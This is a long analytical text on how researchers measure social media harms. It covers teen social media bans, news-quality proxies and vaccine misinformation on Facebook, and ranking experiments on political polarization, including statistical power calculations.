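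This list is much broader than a mood questionnaire, and some of its measures avoid the problems of self-report. Prescriptions and test scores come from official records, so poor memory or a belief that social media is harmful can't distort them directly. But they are indirect measures of harm. Most unhappy teenagers don't take antidepressants, and prescriptions could fall because fewer teenagers are ill or because fewer of them see a doctor. Sleep is closer to the mechanism of harm, since using a phone in bed plainly competes with it.

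One advantage of a national ban over paying individuals to leave is that friends are supposed to leave together. A girl who loses Instagram alone misses what her class is talking about, but if the whole class loses it, they may talk somewhere else. However, a ban is not randomly assigned. Evaluators can compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, or this year with earlier years, but 16-year-olds have also lost contact with younger friends, and other things change from year to year.

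Evaluations need to measure what people lose when they stop using these services, as well as what they gain. Jeff Hancock, who directs the Stanford lab, told Nowak that teenagers use them to keep in touch with their sports teams and grandmothers. An evaluation that measured only reductions in harm would miss the loss of that contact.

The ban also takes away the account and the recommender together, as the deactivation experiments did. If sleep improves, researchers won't be able to tell whether a less gripping feed would have done as much. Trials of partial restrictions could help. The British government's *Social media restriction pilots*, published in 2026, describes tests of a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9pm to 7am and removing the apps altogether. A randomised comparison of the curfew with full removal could show how much of any benefit comes from sleep. But the pilots relied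 on a small number of people describing their own experiences, and the report does not present its findings as evidence of cause.

Evaluators of Australia's ban first need to establish which young people stopped using social media. In a survey before the ban, only one in four young people planned to give it up, and some were already sharing ways to fool the age checks, such as making a double chin. If most 15-year-olds kept their accounts, evaluators would learn as little about the effects of social media from unchanged average well-being as they did from the 30-minute limits. They will need logs to see who stopped, because teenagers with forbidden accounts have an extra reason to misreport their use.

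## Measuring news quality: fact-check flags, source ratings and vaccine content on Facebook

A feed can harm people by leaving them with false beliefs, even if it doesn't make them unhappy. In early 2021 more than 50 million American Facebook users, over a fifth of the total, saw a Chicago Tribune headline about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. The headline added that the CDC was investigating why. Both statements were true, but at the time nobody had evidence that the vaccine had killed him.

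Whether that headline counts as misinformation depends on the measure. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes three ways researchers have defined misinformation. Some judge the credibility of the source, some check the individual claim, and others look for signs of manipulation, such as implying a cause where there may be only a coincidence. The Tribune headline counts as misinformation only under the third definition.

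### Four stand-ins for news quality

| Stand-in | Who judges | What they judge | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check flag | Professional fact-checkers | One story or claim | True stories that mislead, and anything nobody has checked |
| Source rating | Journalists or researchers | A whole website | A misleading headline in a good newspaper |
| Crowd rating | Ordinary users | A website or a story | False beliefs that most of the raters share |
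| Classifier | A model trained on earlier labels | A story, or a theme that runs through many stories | Claims unlike those it learned from |

Facebook's outside fact-checkers could flag a link as false, out of context or a mixture of true and false. Their research takes time, so they can check only a small fraction of posts, and most stories without a flag were never checked. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, the researchers Jennifer Allen and David Rand add that platforms often exempt politicians from checks and give low priority to checking posts from mainstream outlets, although these sources have the largest audiences.

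Fact-checkers also disagree with one another. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Rand and two colleagues had three professionals research the same 207 articles, and their accuracy ratings correlated at about 0.62 on average. Facebook's software had flagged these articles for checking, so they were probably harder to judge than most. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, so researchers lose this measure for newer American posts.

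Rating whole websites is much quicker. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether they correct errors and avoid deceptive headlines. It treats sites that score below 60 as unreliable. More than 41% of the about 5,000 sites it had rated scored below 60, according to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, a study of what happens when people see the ratings.

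*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the experts broadly agreed on which sites were better, but any cut-off between low and high quality is more arbitrary. On a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.60 labels 80% of the sites in a set rated by professional fact-checkers as low quality, but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, partly because the two sets cover different sites. The Chicago Tribune scored 0.92 with NewsGuard, 0.90 with Ad Fontes Media and 0.58 with the fact-checkers. With this threshold, a researcher would count the headline about the doctor as reliable news using either of the first two ratings, but as unreliable news using the fact-checkers' rating.

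Site ratings also don't capture differences between stories from the same site. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often republish accurate reports from news agencies, and that a good newspaper can get a story wrong.

Crowds do better than one might expect. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and Rand published a test in which almost 2,000 Americans rated their trust in 60 sites. With Democrats and Republicans given equal weight, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Much of this success came from people distrusting sites they had never heard of, a habit that would also penalise a good new local paper. Crowds can judge single stories too. In the study of 207 articles, small, politically balanced groups who read only the headline and opening agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. (The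 "good for the world" surveys ask users for a looser judgement of the same kind.)

A classifier labels the same story the same way every time, but it repeats any mistakes in the labels it was trained on. Some newer systems follow stories from site to site. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) describes one that crawls news sites, uses a language model to group articles by narrative, estimates each site's stance and infers which sites take stories from which others. Unlike a site rating, it can trace a claim from an unreliable site into a respectable newspaper. But the sites that carried a story are weak evidence of whether it is true. For example, both reliable and unreliable sites commonly took stories from the Daily Mail.

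### Exposure times persuasive effect

All four methods rate the news itself. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, tried to measure what the news did to people. They reasoned that a story has to be seen, and has to persuade those who see it, before it can do widespread harm. In simplified form:

impact of a link = share of users who see it × average change in vaccination intention when someone sees it

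They estimated the second term with two experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes in detail. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and answered again. Seeing a single false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly by age, party or previous intentions, but it varied a lot between items, and some did not lower intentions.

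The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine stories widely shared on Facebook. A separate group rated how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the last rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site made no significant difference. False headlines did more damage than true ones, but once the researchers accounted for how harmful a headline made the vaccine sound, its falsity no longer had a significant effect.

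The drop in vaccination intentions depended mainly on what the headline implied. This undermines both flags and source ratings as measures of harm, because a flag records whether a claim is false and a rating records who published it.

To extend the results from 130 headlines to everything people saw, the team took all 13,206 links about the vaccine that were published in the first three months of 2021 and shared publicly more than 100 times. It used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of each one. Even the headlines in the experiments needed a model, because the direct measurements were so noisy. If the second experiment had split its participants evenly, each headline would have had about 110 readers. If individual changes in intention have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for one headline is almost one point, which is about as large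 as the effects themselves.

Facebook supplied the view counts. Links about the vaccine had 2.7 billion views, or about 12 for each of the platform's 233 million American users. Flagged links had 8.7 million views, which is 0.3% of the total, or one view for every 27 users.

Allen and colleagues estimated that flagged links had lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged links that encouraged doubt about the vaccine had lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. As a rough check on the first figure, multiplying 0.037 flagged views per user by a loss of 1.5 points per view gives an average loss of 0.056 points.

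The next table shows the multiplication for two links. The Tribune story's view count comes from MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), but its 0.5-point effect is invented, as is the entire false story.

| Link | Views | Loss of intention per view (points) | People put off | Average loss over 233 million users (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
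| False story about microchips in the vaccine | 500,000 | 1.5 | 7,500 | 0.003 |
| Tribune story about the doctor | 54.9 million | 0.5 | 274,500 | 0.118 |

The false story is three times as persuasive, but the true one deters almost 37 times as many people. The comparison hardly depends on the exact effect of the Tribune headline, because the headline would have done as much damage as all the flagged links together if each view had lowered intentions by only 0.21 points.

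### How far to trust the 46-fold gap

Facebook ranked flagged links lower, so their small audience is partly the result of fact-checking. The 0.05 points measure the damage these links did with fact-checking in place, and the links would probably have done more without it. The small figure is therefore not evidence that fact-checking is pointless. If flags and demotion had cut the links' audience by 80%, for example, the damage without these measures would have been 0.25 points, which is still only a ninth of the damage from unflagged stories.

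The data also left out videos, photos and plain text, so the researchers reasonably treat their total as a lower bound. But the ratio isn't necessarily a lower bound, because outright falsehoods may be more common in home-made videos than in links to news sites.

On the other hand, a fuller set of links might have made flagged content look even rarer. The data included only links with more than 100 public shares, and people share false news in public more readily than they read it. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which fake-news sites received 7.0% of clicks on widely shared Facebook links but 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

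Another problem is that adding up the links' effects is accurate only if someone's tenth worrying story has the same effect as the first. Repetition makes claims more believable, but van der Linden and colleagues report that the largest increases come with the first few exposures. If later stories add little, 2.28 points is too high. The figure also counts only the stories that lowered intentions, so it isn't the net effect of vaccine news on Facebook, some of which presumably encouraged people to get the vaccine.

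### From a survey answer to a vaccination

Both experiments measured people's stated intentions, so the researchers' often-quoted estimate that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated also depends on how many intentions lead to vaccination. In El País's *Misleading headlines in mainstream media are more dangerous than outright fake news* (2024), Allen explains that the team assumed, based on other research, that vaccine uptake is 60% of intention. A loss of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million users is 5.3 million intentions, and 60% of that is 3.2 million people. If only a fifth of the lost intentions had become missed vaccinations, the figure would be 1.1 million. Allen calls the 3 million estimate speculative.

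In the research that van der Linden and colleagues reviewed, misinformation typically had very large effects on beliefs, much smaller ones on attitudes, and small ones on intentions. Few studies had measured behaviour. Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem*, argue that nobody has established that false beliefs cause harmful behaviour. That seems too strong for vaccines, since one study that van der Linden and colleagues cite found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles vaccine reduced childhood immunisation in Italy. But that study did not assign its groups at random, and it doesn't show how many missed vaccinations a given fall in stated intentions would produce.

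A survey is also an artificial setting for reading news. Participants saw one headline, knew they would be questioned about it, and answered within minutes. On Facebook the same headline appears among personal posts and adverts, and many people counted as viewing it probably don't read it. Budak and colleagues note that effects on beliefs and attitudes tend to fade quickly and that competing messages weaken them. But showing only headlines was realistic, because most people who see a link never open it. People had to open the Tribune article to read that the cause of death was uncertain.

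These doubts affect the estimated size of the harm more than the comparison between the two kinds of story. If half of all views on Facebook go unread, both estimates halve and the ratio stays at 46. The ratio would change if the two kinds of story had different audiences. People who seek out fringe sites may have already made up their minds, in which case a test on the general public exaggerates the effect of flagged links on them.

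### Accurate stories and misleading conclusions

Even a perfect estimate of lost vaccinations would not measure the quality of news. An accurate report of a confirmed side effect would also lower intentions to vaccinate, and the formula would count it as harm, even though some readers might be making a better decision. The study's researchers acknowledge part of this difficulty, describing the balance between free expression and preventing harm as a normative question "with no straightforward solution" (Penn Engineering, *Reexamining Misinformation*, 2024).

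In their Scientific American article, Allen and Rand suggest a better test of whether a story misleads: measure its effect on the relevant beliefs. Suppose a vaccine kills one person in a million. If readers of one story come away thinking it kills one in a thousand, the story has misled them, even if every sentence is true. Readers of another story had assumed the vaccine had no risks and now give roughly the right figure. Both stories may lower intentions to get vaccinated equally, but only the first has made its readers worse informed. The test only works when the right answer is known, and in January 2021 nobody yet knew why the doctor had died.

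True stories on other subjects can also mislead. Before the 2020 election, the most popular story on Facebook was about military ballots found in the rubbish, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but Allen points out that the headline didn't say there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. A reader who already suspected fraud could take the headline as proof.

Researchers have looked for this pattern on Twitter, using posts from May 2018 to November 2021 matched to American voter records. They compared articles from reliable outlets that were shared by people who also shared fake news with other articles from the same outlets. The first group was significantly more likely to contain narratives that also appeared in fake news. This is consistent with people using respectable reporting to make a misleading claim more credible, though the overlap doesn't reveal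 anyone's motives. Source ratings would have missed this pattern because every article came from an outlet rated as reliable.

*Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 popular stories from partisan sites and found that nearly all spun reporting by established outlets instead of inventing facts. A fact-checker who checked only whether the events had happened would have passed many of these stories.

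### How common misinformation is

In 2024 *Nature* published two opposing articles on misinformation in the same issue. In one, Budak and colleagues argued that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and concentrated among a small fringe who seek it out. They attributed exaggerated claims largely to figures reported without a denominator. For example, Facebook reported that Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but their posts were about 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. Around that election, 490 untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. With television included, fake-news sites made up about 0.1% of the average American's media consumption.

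Exposure is also very uneven. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites during the 2016 campaign. In a study covering 2016 to 2019, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content. Budak and colleagues think demand explains more of this than algorithms do. They point out that in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment, the ranked feed showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did.

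Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) took the other side in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. In a longer reply, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argued that misinformation is far from negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions and does affect important beliefs and behaviour. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, likewise attributed the low figures to a narrow definition that covers only false claims from unreliable clickbait sites. This is a little unfair to Budak and colleagues, who reviewed many studies with different definitions and acknowledged the main weakness themselves. Site ratings overstate exposure to falsehood because unreliable sites also publish true stories, while fact-checks understate it because most false stories never get checked.

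Much of the dispute comes from differing definitions, as the vaccine data show. In one three-month set of vaccine links on Facebook, flagged links received 0.3% of the views and links from low-credibility sites received 5.1%, 17 times as many. Unflagged stories implying that vaccines were harmful received at least 7%, or hundreds of millions of views.

Small differences in quality among reliable sites can also matter more than large differences between reliable and low-credibility sites, because reliable sites get far more views. Out of 1,000 views, 51 go to low-credibility sites and 949 go to other sites. If 40% of the views of low-credibility sites and 3% of the views of other sites went to misleading stories, that would be about 20 and 28 misleading views respectively. Most misleading views would therefore come from sites with good ratings.

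Under a very broad definition, where misinformation is anything that leaves people misinformed, it is harmful by definition, and researchers can no longer ask whether a given kind of story does harm. The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Duncan Watts co-wrote both the article on low exposure and the vaccine study, and the two are compatible because outright falsehoods are rare but misleading stories from mainstream outlets are not. Sander van der Linden co-wrote the consensus statement and both replies by Ecker and colleagues, so these three don't amount to independent support.

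The choice of statistic should depend on the harm. For vaccine content, the average effect over all users is a sensible measure because every missed vaccination makes it easier for a virus to spread. The average would be a poor measure for political violence because, like prevalence, it hides whether a few people see most of the harmful stories. Budak and colleagues therefore want platforms to report exposure among the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content. They expect the problem to be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where data and moderation are scarcer.

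### What readers learn

Good journalism in a feed doesn't help users who scroll past it, and people can read poor sources without believing them. Americans over 65 are more likely than younger adults to see and share false stories on social media, yet van der Linden and colleagues report that older adults are better at telling true headlines from false ones. Anyone judging older users by the links they share would conclude that they are worse at it.

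Measuring what people know requires a test. Researchers typically write short true and false statements about recent events and ask people which ones they believe. Counting only the false beliefs is a mistake, as these invented results from a quiz with ten true and ten false statements show.

| Reader | True statements believed | False statements believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the news closely | 8 | 2 | 6 |
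| Believes everything | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Believes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader who believes no news has no false beliefs, but is no better at telling true from false than one who believes all of it. This matters for evaluating feeds because a warning label or a lesson in spotting fake news may make people more suspicious of all news. If readers go from believing seven true and five false statements to believing five true and three false, they hold 40% fewer false beliefs, but they still believe only two more true statements than false ones.

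People also guess on such quizzes, so a wrong answer may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a false belief. A "don't know" option and a question about confidence help to separate the two. Some people give the answer that flatters their party. The choice of statements also matters, because a quiz on national politics would not measure what a reader had learned about a local water supply or a vaccine's side effects.

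Still, news-knowledge quizzes can detect effects that source ratings can't. In the 2018 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, those who left scored about 0.19 SD lower on news knowledge than those who stayed, an effect about twice as large as their gain in well-being. People were learning something from the news on Facebook, whatever its average quality. Showing more news to people already on a platform may affect their knowledge less, since the Add News arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not raise news knowledge.

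When researchers gave people a browser extension that displayed NewsGuard's source ratings, it also had limited average effects on the quality of the news they read and did not reduce their misperceptions.

Counts of links to low-rated sites can also be too coarse to show whether teaching people to spot manipulation works. One experiment in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* showed Twitter users a video about manipulation techniques, then counted their links to sites that NewsGuard scored below 60. Such links appeared in about 0.47% of link-carrying tweets in both the treated and comparison groups. But this count would not have changed if the video had taught people to see through headlines like the Chicago Tribune's about the doctor, because NewsGuard scores the Tribune 92. A follow-up survey was more informative because it asked people to rate individual items,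 and it also found no significant benefit.

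## Measuring political hostility: the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

People can follow the news closely and still be hostile to the other party. Most large experiments on real platforms had found that ranked feeds had no effect on this hostility, though critics have long blamed the feeds for some of it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. Hostility between the parties fell slightly, as did participants' ratings of their experiences on the platforms.

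### How the feeling thermometer works

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a scale on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral.

gap = rating of own party − rating of other party

The average gap in the experiment was about 40 points. Stray and colleagues combined it with a similar gap in how comfortable people would be having friends from each party and expressed the resulting index in standard deviations.

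Subtracting one rating from the other corrects for people who rate everybody warmly, but it hides which feeling has changed.

| Invented ratings | Own party | Other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voter before the experiment | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| The same voter, warmer towards opponents | 75 | 36.5 | 38.5 |
| The same voter, cooler towards own party | 73.5 | 35 | 38.5 |
| Someone who despises both parties | 10 | 10 | 0 |

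The second and third rows count as equal progress, although the voter dislikes opponents less only in the second. In the experiment, feelings towards the other party improved by 0.025 SD and feelings towards people's own party cooled by 0.028 SD. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. The evidence that the gap narrowed is therefore stronger than the evidence that people came to dislike their opponents less.

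Researchers also have to decide whose feelings to measure, and towards whom. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of people who left Facebook in France, measured the gap in feelings between parties. It also measured the gap between feelings towards citizens with and without an immigrant background, an important social division in France.

### Whether dislike leads to anything worse

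Disliking the other party is legal and sometimes reasonable. Stray and colleagues treat it as a harm because it may lead people to tolerate attacks on democracy, or even violence. They acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence for this link.

The disagreement is largely about whether affective polarization causes weaker support for democratic norms. Kingzette and colleagues, in *How affective polarization undermines support for democratic norms* (2021), found that the most polarized Americans tended to support constitutional protections when their own party was out of power and oppose them when it was in power. But a third factor, such as following what party leaders say, could produce both the dislike of the other party and the double standard. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood tested the causal claim in *Does affective polarization undermine democratic norms or accountability? Maybe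 not* (2023). Their experiments changed how people felt about the other party, but support for democratic norms did not change.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge adds a little evidence for doubting that reducing polarization also reduces support for political violence. It asked participants when it is acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders and whether political violence is justified. Support for violence did not fall along with polarization. The estimate was a rise of 0.020 SD, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 0.015 SD.

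That result has its own weaknesses. If most people already answer close to "never", their answers have little room to fall. It is also unclear which question respondents saw. The registered question asked whether violence by the respondent's own party is justified, but the questionnaire printed with the paper asks about violence by the other party, which is a very different question.

Someone who rejects the link to violence could still object to affective polarization because it spoils friendships and family dinners. For that person, the thermometer measures something close to the harm itself, and the question about cross-party friendship comes even closer. An evaluator who cares about democracy needs separate measures of democratic attitudes and behaviour.

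### Five alternative rankings

Three of the five rankings came from a competition in which academics submitted designs to a panel of judges. The organisers chose the other two, which use Google Jigsaw's Perspective classifier and which Jigsaw partly funded. The toxicity filter that unexpectedly raised anxiety also used Perspective.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
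| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar traits |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a Democrat opposing reparations |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value |
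| Add News | Added stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which rearranged them and sent them back. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them in their original order, so both groups had the same delay.

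The team screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000, mostly on finding participants. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for the week required to be included. Of these, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The survey before the election drew 5,700 responses, and the one before the inauguration in January drew 3,739. Dropout rates were similar in the treatment and control groups, so dropout is less likely to have biased the comparison between them, but the people who remained may still not be typical.

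The experiment lasted six months, but the survey answers reflect shorter exposure. The two Perspective rankings began on 6 September and the other three in early October, except on Facebook, where those three began on 21 October. The two follow-up surveys began on 29 October and 10 January. Nobody had more than about four and a half months of treatment before answering, and some answered the first survey after seeing a changed Facebook feed for little more than a week. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured lasting effects, because users tend to adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That is plausible for the January answers but not for those given before the election.

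### Classifiers as proxies inside the treatment

The thermometer is a proxy for hostility in the outcome. The rankings needed another kind of proxy, a score that picks out posts likely to make hostility better or worse. For the second Perspective ranking the formula was:

score = average of bridging traits − ½ × average of divisive traits − ½ × average of toxic traits

The six bridging traits are affinity, compassion, curiosity, personal story, reasoning and respect. The divisive group contains fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxic group contains toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. The first Perspective ranking used only the bridging average.

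| Invented scores | Bridging | Divisive | Toxic | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant describes how her landlord cheated her | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Thanks to neighbours after a storm | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An insult to the other party's voters | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

Both formulas rank the insult last. The second also ranks the tenant below the neighbours because she is angry, and would do so even if her complaint were entirely true. A formula like this measures how people write, so it can demote a justified protest along with a baseless one.

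Jigsaw trained the classifiers on nearly 12,000 comments labelled by people. On test data, the chance that a classifier would score a random comment with its trait above a random comment without it ranged from 86% to 97%. The figure for the "nuance" classifier was 88%, but on real feeds it responded mostly to the length of a comment, so the team dropped it. They also dropped the classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language because they flagged too many constructive posts.

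Some of the other proxies were tested less. Diverse Approval asked GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to rate from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and an average Democrat. A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3. Nobody systematically checked these ratings against real Republicans and Democrats. A weak result for this ranking could therefore mean either that posts that both sides like don't reduce hostility, or that the model is bad at finding them.

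The design avoids one kind of circularity because classifiers selected the posts and a separate survey measured the effect on people. Meta, by contrast, ranked Reels by predicted survey answers and judged the result by the same kind of answer. If the Challenge team had just reported that feeds became less toxic, it would have shown only that the software worked. In a 2026 lecture about the project, Ceren Budak, one of the researchers, discussed the reliance on toxicity scores and the difficulty of constructing outcomes.

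### What changed and what did not

Before the treatments began, the team listed ten primary outcomes in a public registry (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*): mental health, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, affective polarization, empathy, political knowledge, meaningful connection, experiences on the platforms, negative emotions, and social media use. Registration makes it harder to test many outcomes and report only the flattering ones. The team later merged the connection and platform-experience outcomes into one index made up of the Neely Center's questions.

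The next table compares all five rankings together with the control group. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Change (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| User experience | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Empathy for the other side | +0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
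| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 |
| Belief that the other side supports violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to 0.071 |

The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 points, which is less than 4% of the average gap. Stray and colleagues note that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the fall reverses about two and a half years of growth. The thermometer result is significant only at the 10% level, though the combined index is significant at the usual 5% level.

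Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. A strict correction for ten outcomes divides the 0.05 threshold by ten, to 0.005. The fall in user experience, with a p-value of about 0.002, would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarization, at about 0.02, would not. By this standard, the evidence that the new feeds made people's experiences worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced hostility.

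Trust in people generally, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which fits the idea that participants came to view strangers more favourably. The printed scale runs from trust at 0 to caution at 100, so the team presumably reversed it before reporting the result.

Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 11%), but 0.32 more on X (about 11%). The percentages are this large because participants used these sites on their computers for only about ten minutes a day in total. The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement", which is fair for X, but Facebook has rejected changes that reduced use by far less than 7%.

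Even these figures may not describe all five rankings. They almost exactly match the estimates for the two Perspective rankings combined, although Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. In a simple average of all five, time on X increased by only 0.13 minutes. The rankings' different start dates, and the way the statistical model handled them, may explain the match.

### Why earlier experiments found less

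Three experiments by academics and Meta during the 2020 election had tested simpler changes, each for three months. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics.

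Researchers ran two later experiments on X without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either the ranked or the chronological feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension and a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in the feed.

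| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological instead of ranked | 3 months | No significant change |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | No reshares | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | No significant change |
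| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 10 days, the first 3 without changes | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 points smaller |

The successful experiments targeted the tone and content of posts, while the others changed their order or source. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which had 23,377 participants, posts from like-minded sources fell from 54% to 36% of what the treated group saw, but uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%, or about one fewer a day. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91% among people whose feeds had been about one-tenth such posts. If hostile posts cause hostility, the second experiment was much more likely to show it.

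Piccardi and colleagues defined hostile posts by eight traits, including partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if a language model found at least four of them. All 1,256 participants had feeds that were at least 5% political. Reducing and increasing hostile posts moved ratings of the other party by similar amounts in opposite directions. This makes a fluke less likely, though each result only just reached statistical significance. Reducing hostile posts also lowered anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4 in questions placed in the feed, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions.

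Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point effect as similar to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about feelings towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points also include people feeling less warmly towards their own. If half of the 1.5 points came from each side, as the combined figures suggest, feelings towards the other party warmed by about 0.7 points, a third of the earlier effect. A smaller effect would be unsurprising, since many participants in Stray and colleagues' larger study hardly used X and none were required to have a political feed.

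A 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, with 4,965 people, shows how the choice of outcome can change a study's conclusion. Among people who had been using X's chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, they became more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Affective polarization hardly changed, so researchers who measured only polarization would have concluded that X's ranking had no political effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities.

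Switching the ranking off did not reverse the change. People who had tried the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after the ranking was switched off. This is a good reason not to read the 2020 chronological-feed result as proof that Facebook's ranking never affected anyone's politics. The two groups on X may also have differed in other ways, because people have to choose the chronological feed.

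### How many people it takes to detect 0.03 SD

For two equal groups, a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% level requires

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the four-in-five chance, which statisticians call 80% power. With d = 0.03, the result is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

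The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had far fewer participants, but they had answered the same questions before the treatment. Someone who starts with a gap of 70 points will probably still have a large one in January, so adjusting for the earlier answers removes much of the noise. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, this adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². Assuming r = 0.8, the required sample size drops from 17,400 to about 6,300.

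The standard error for polarization was 0.012 SD, so the experiment had 80% power only for effects of at least about 0.034 SD (2.8 × 0.012). If the true effect equals the estimated reduction of 0.027 SD, an identical experiment would reach significance only about three times in five, so a failed replication would be weak evidence against the finding. An estimated reduction also had to be at least 0.024 SD to be significant. If the true reduction is 0.015 SD, any significant estimate of it from an experiment of this size would therefore be too large.

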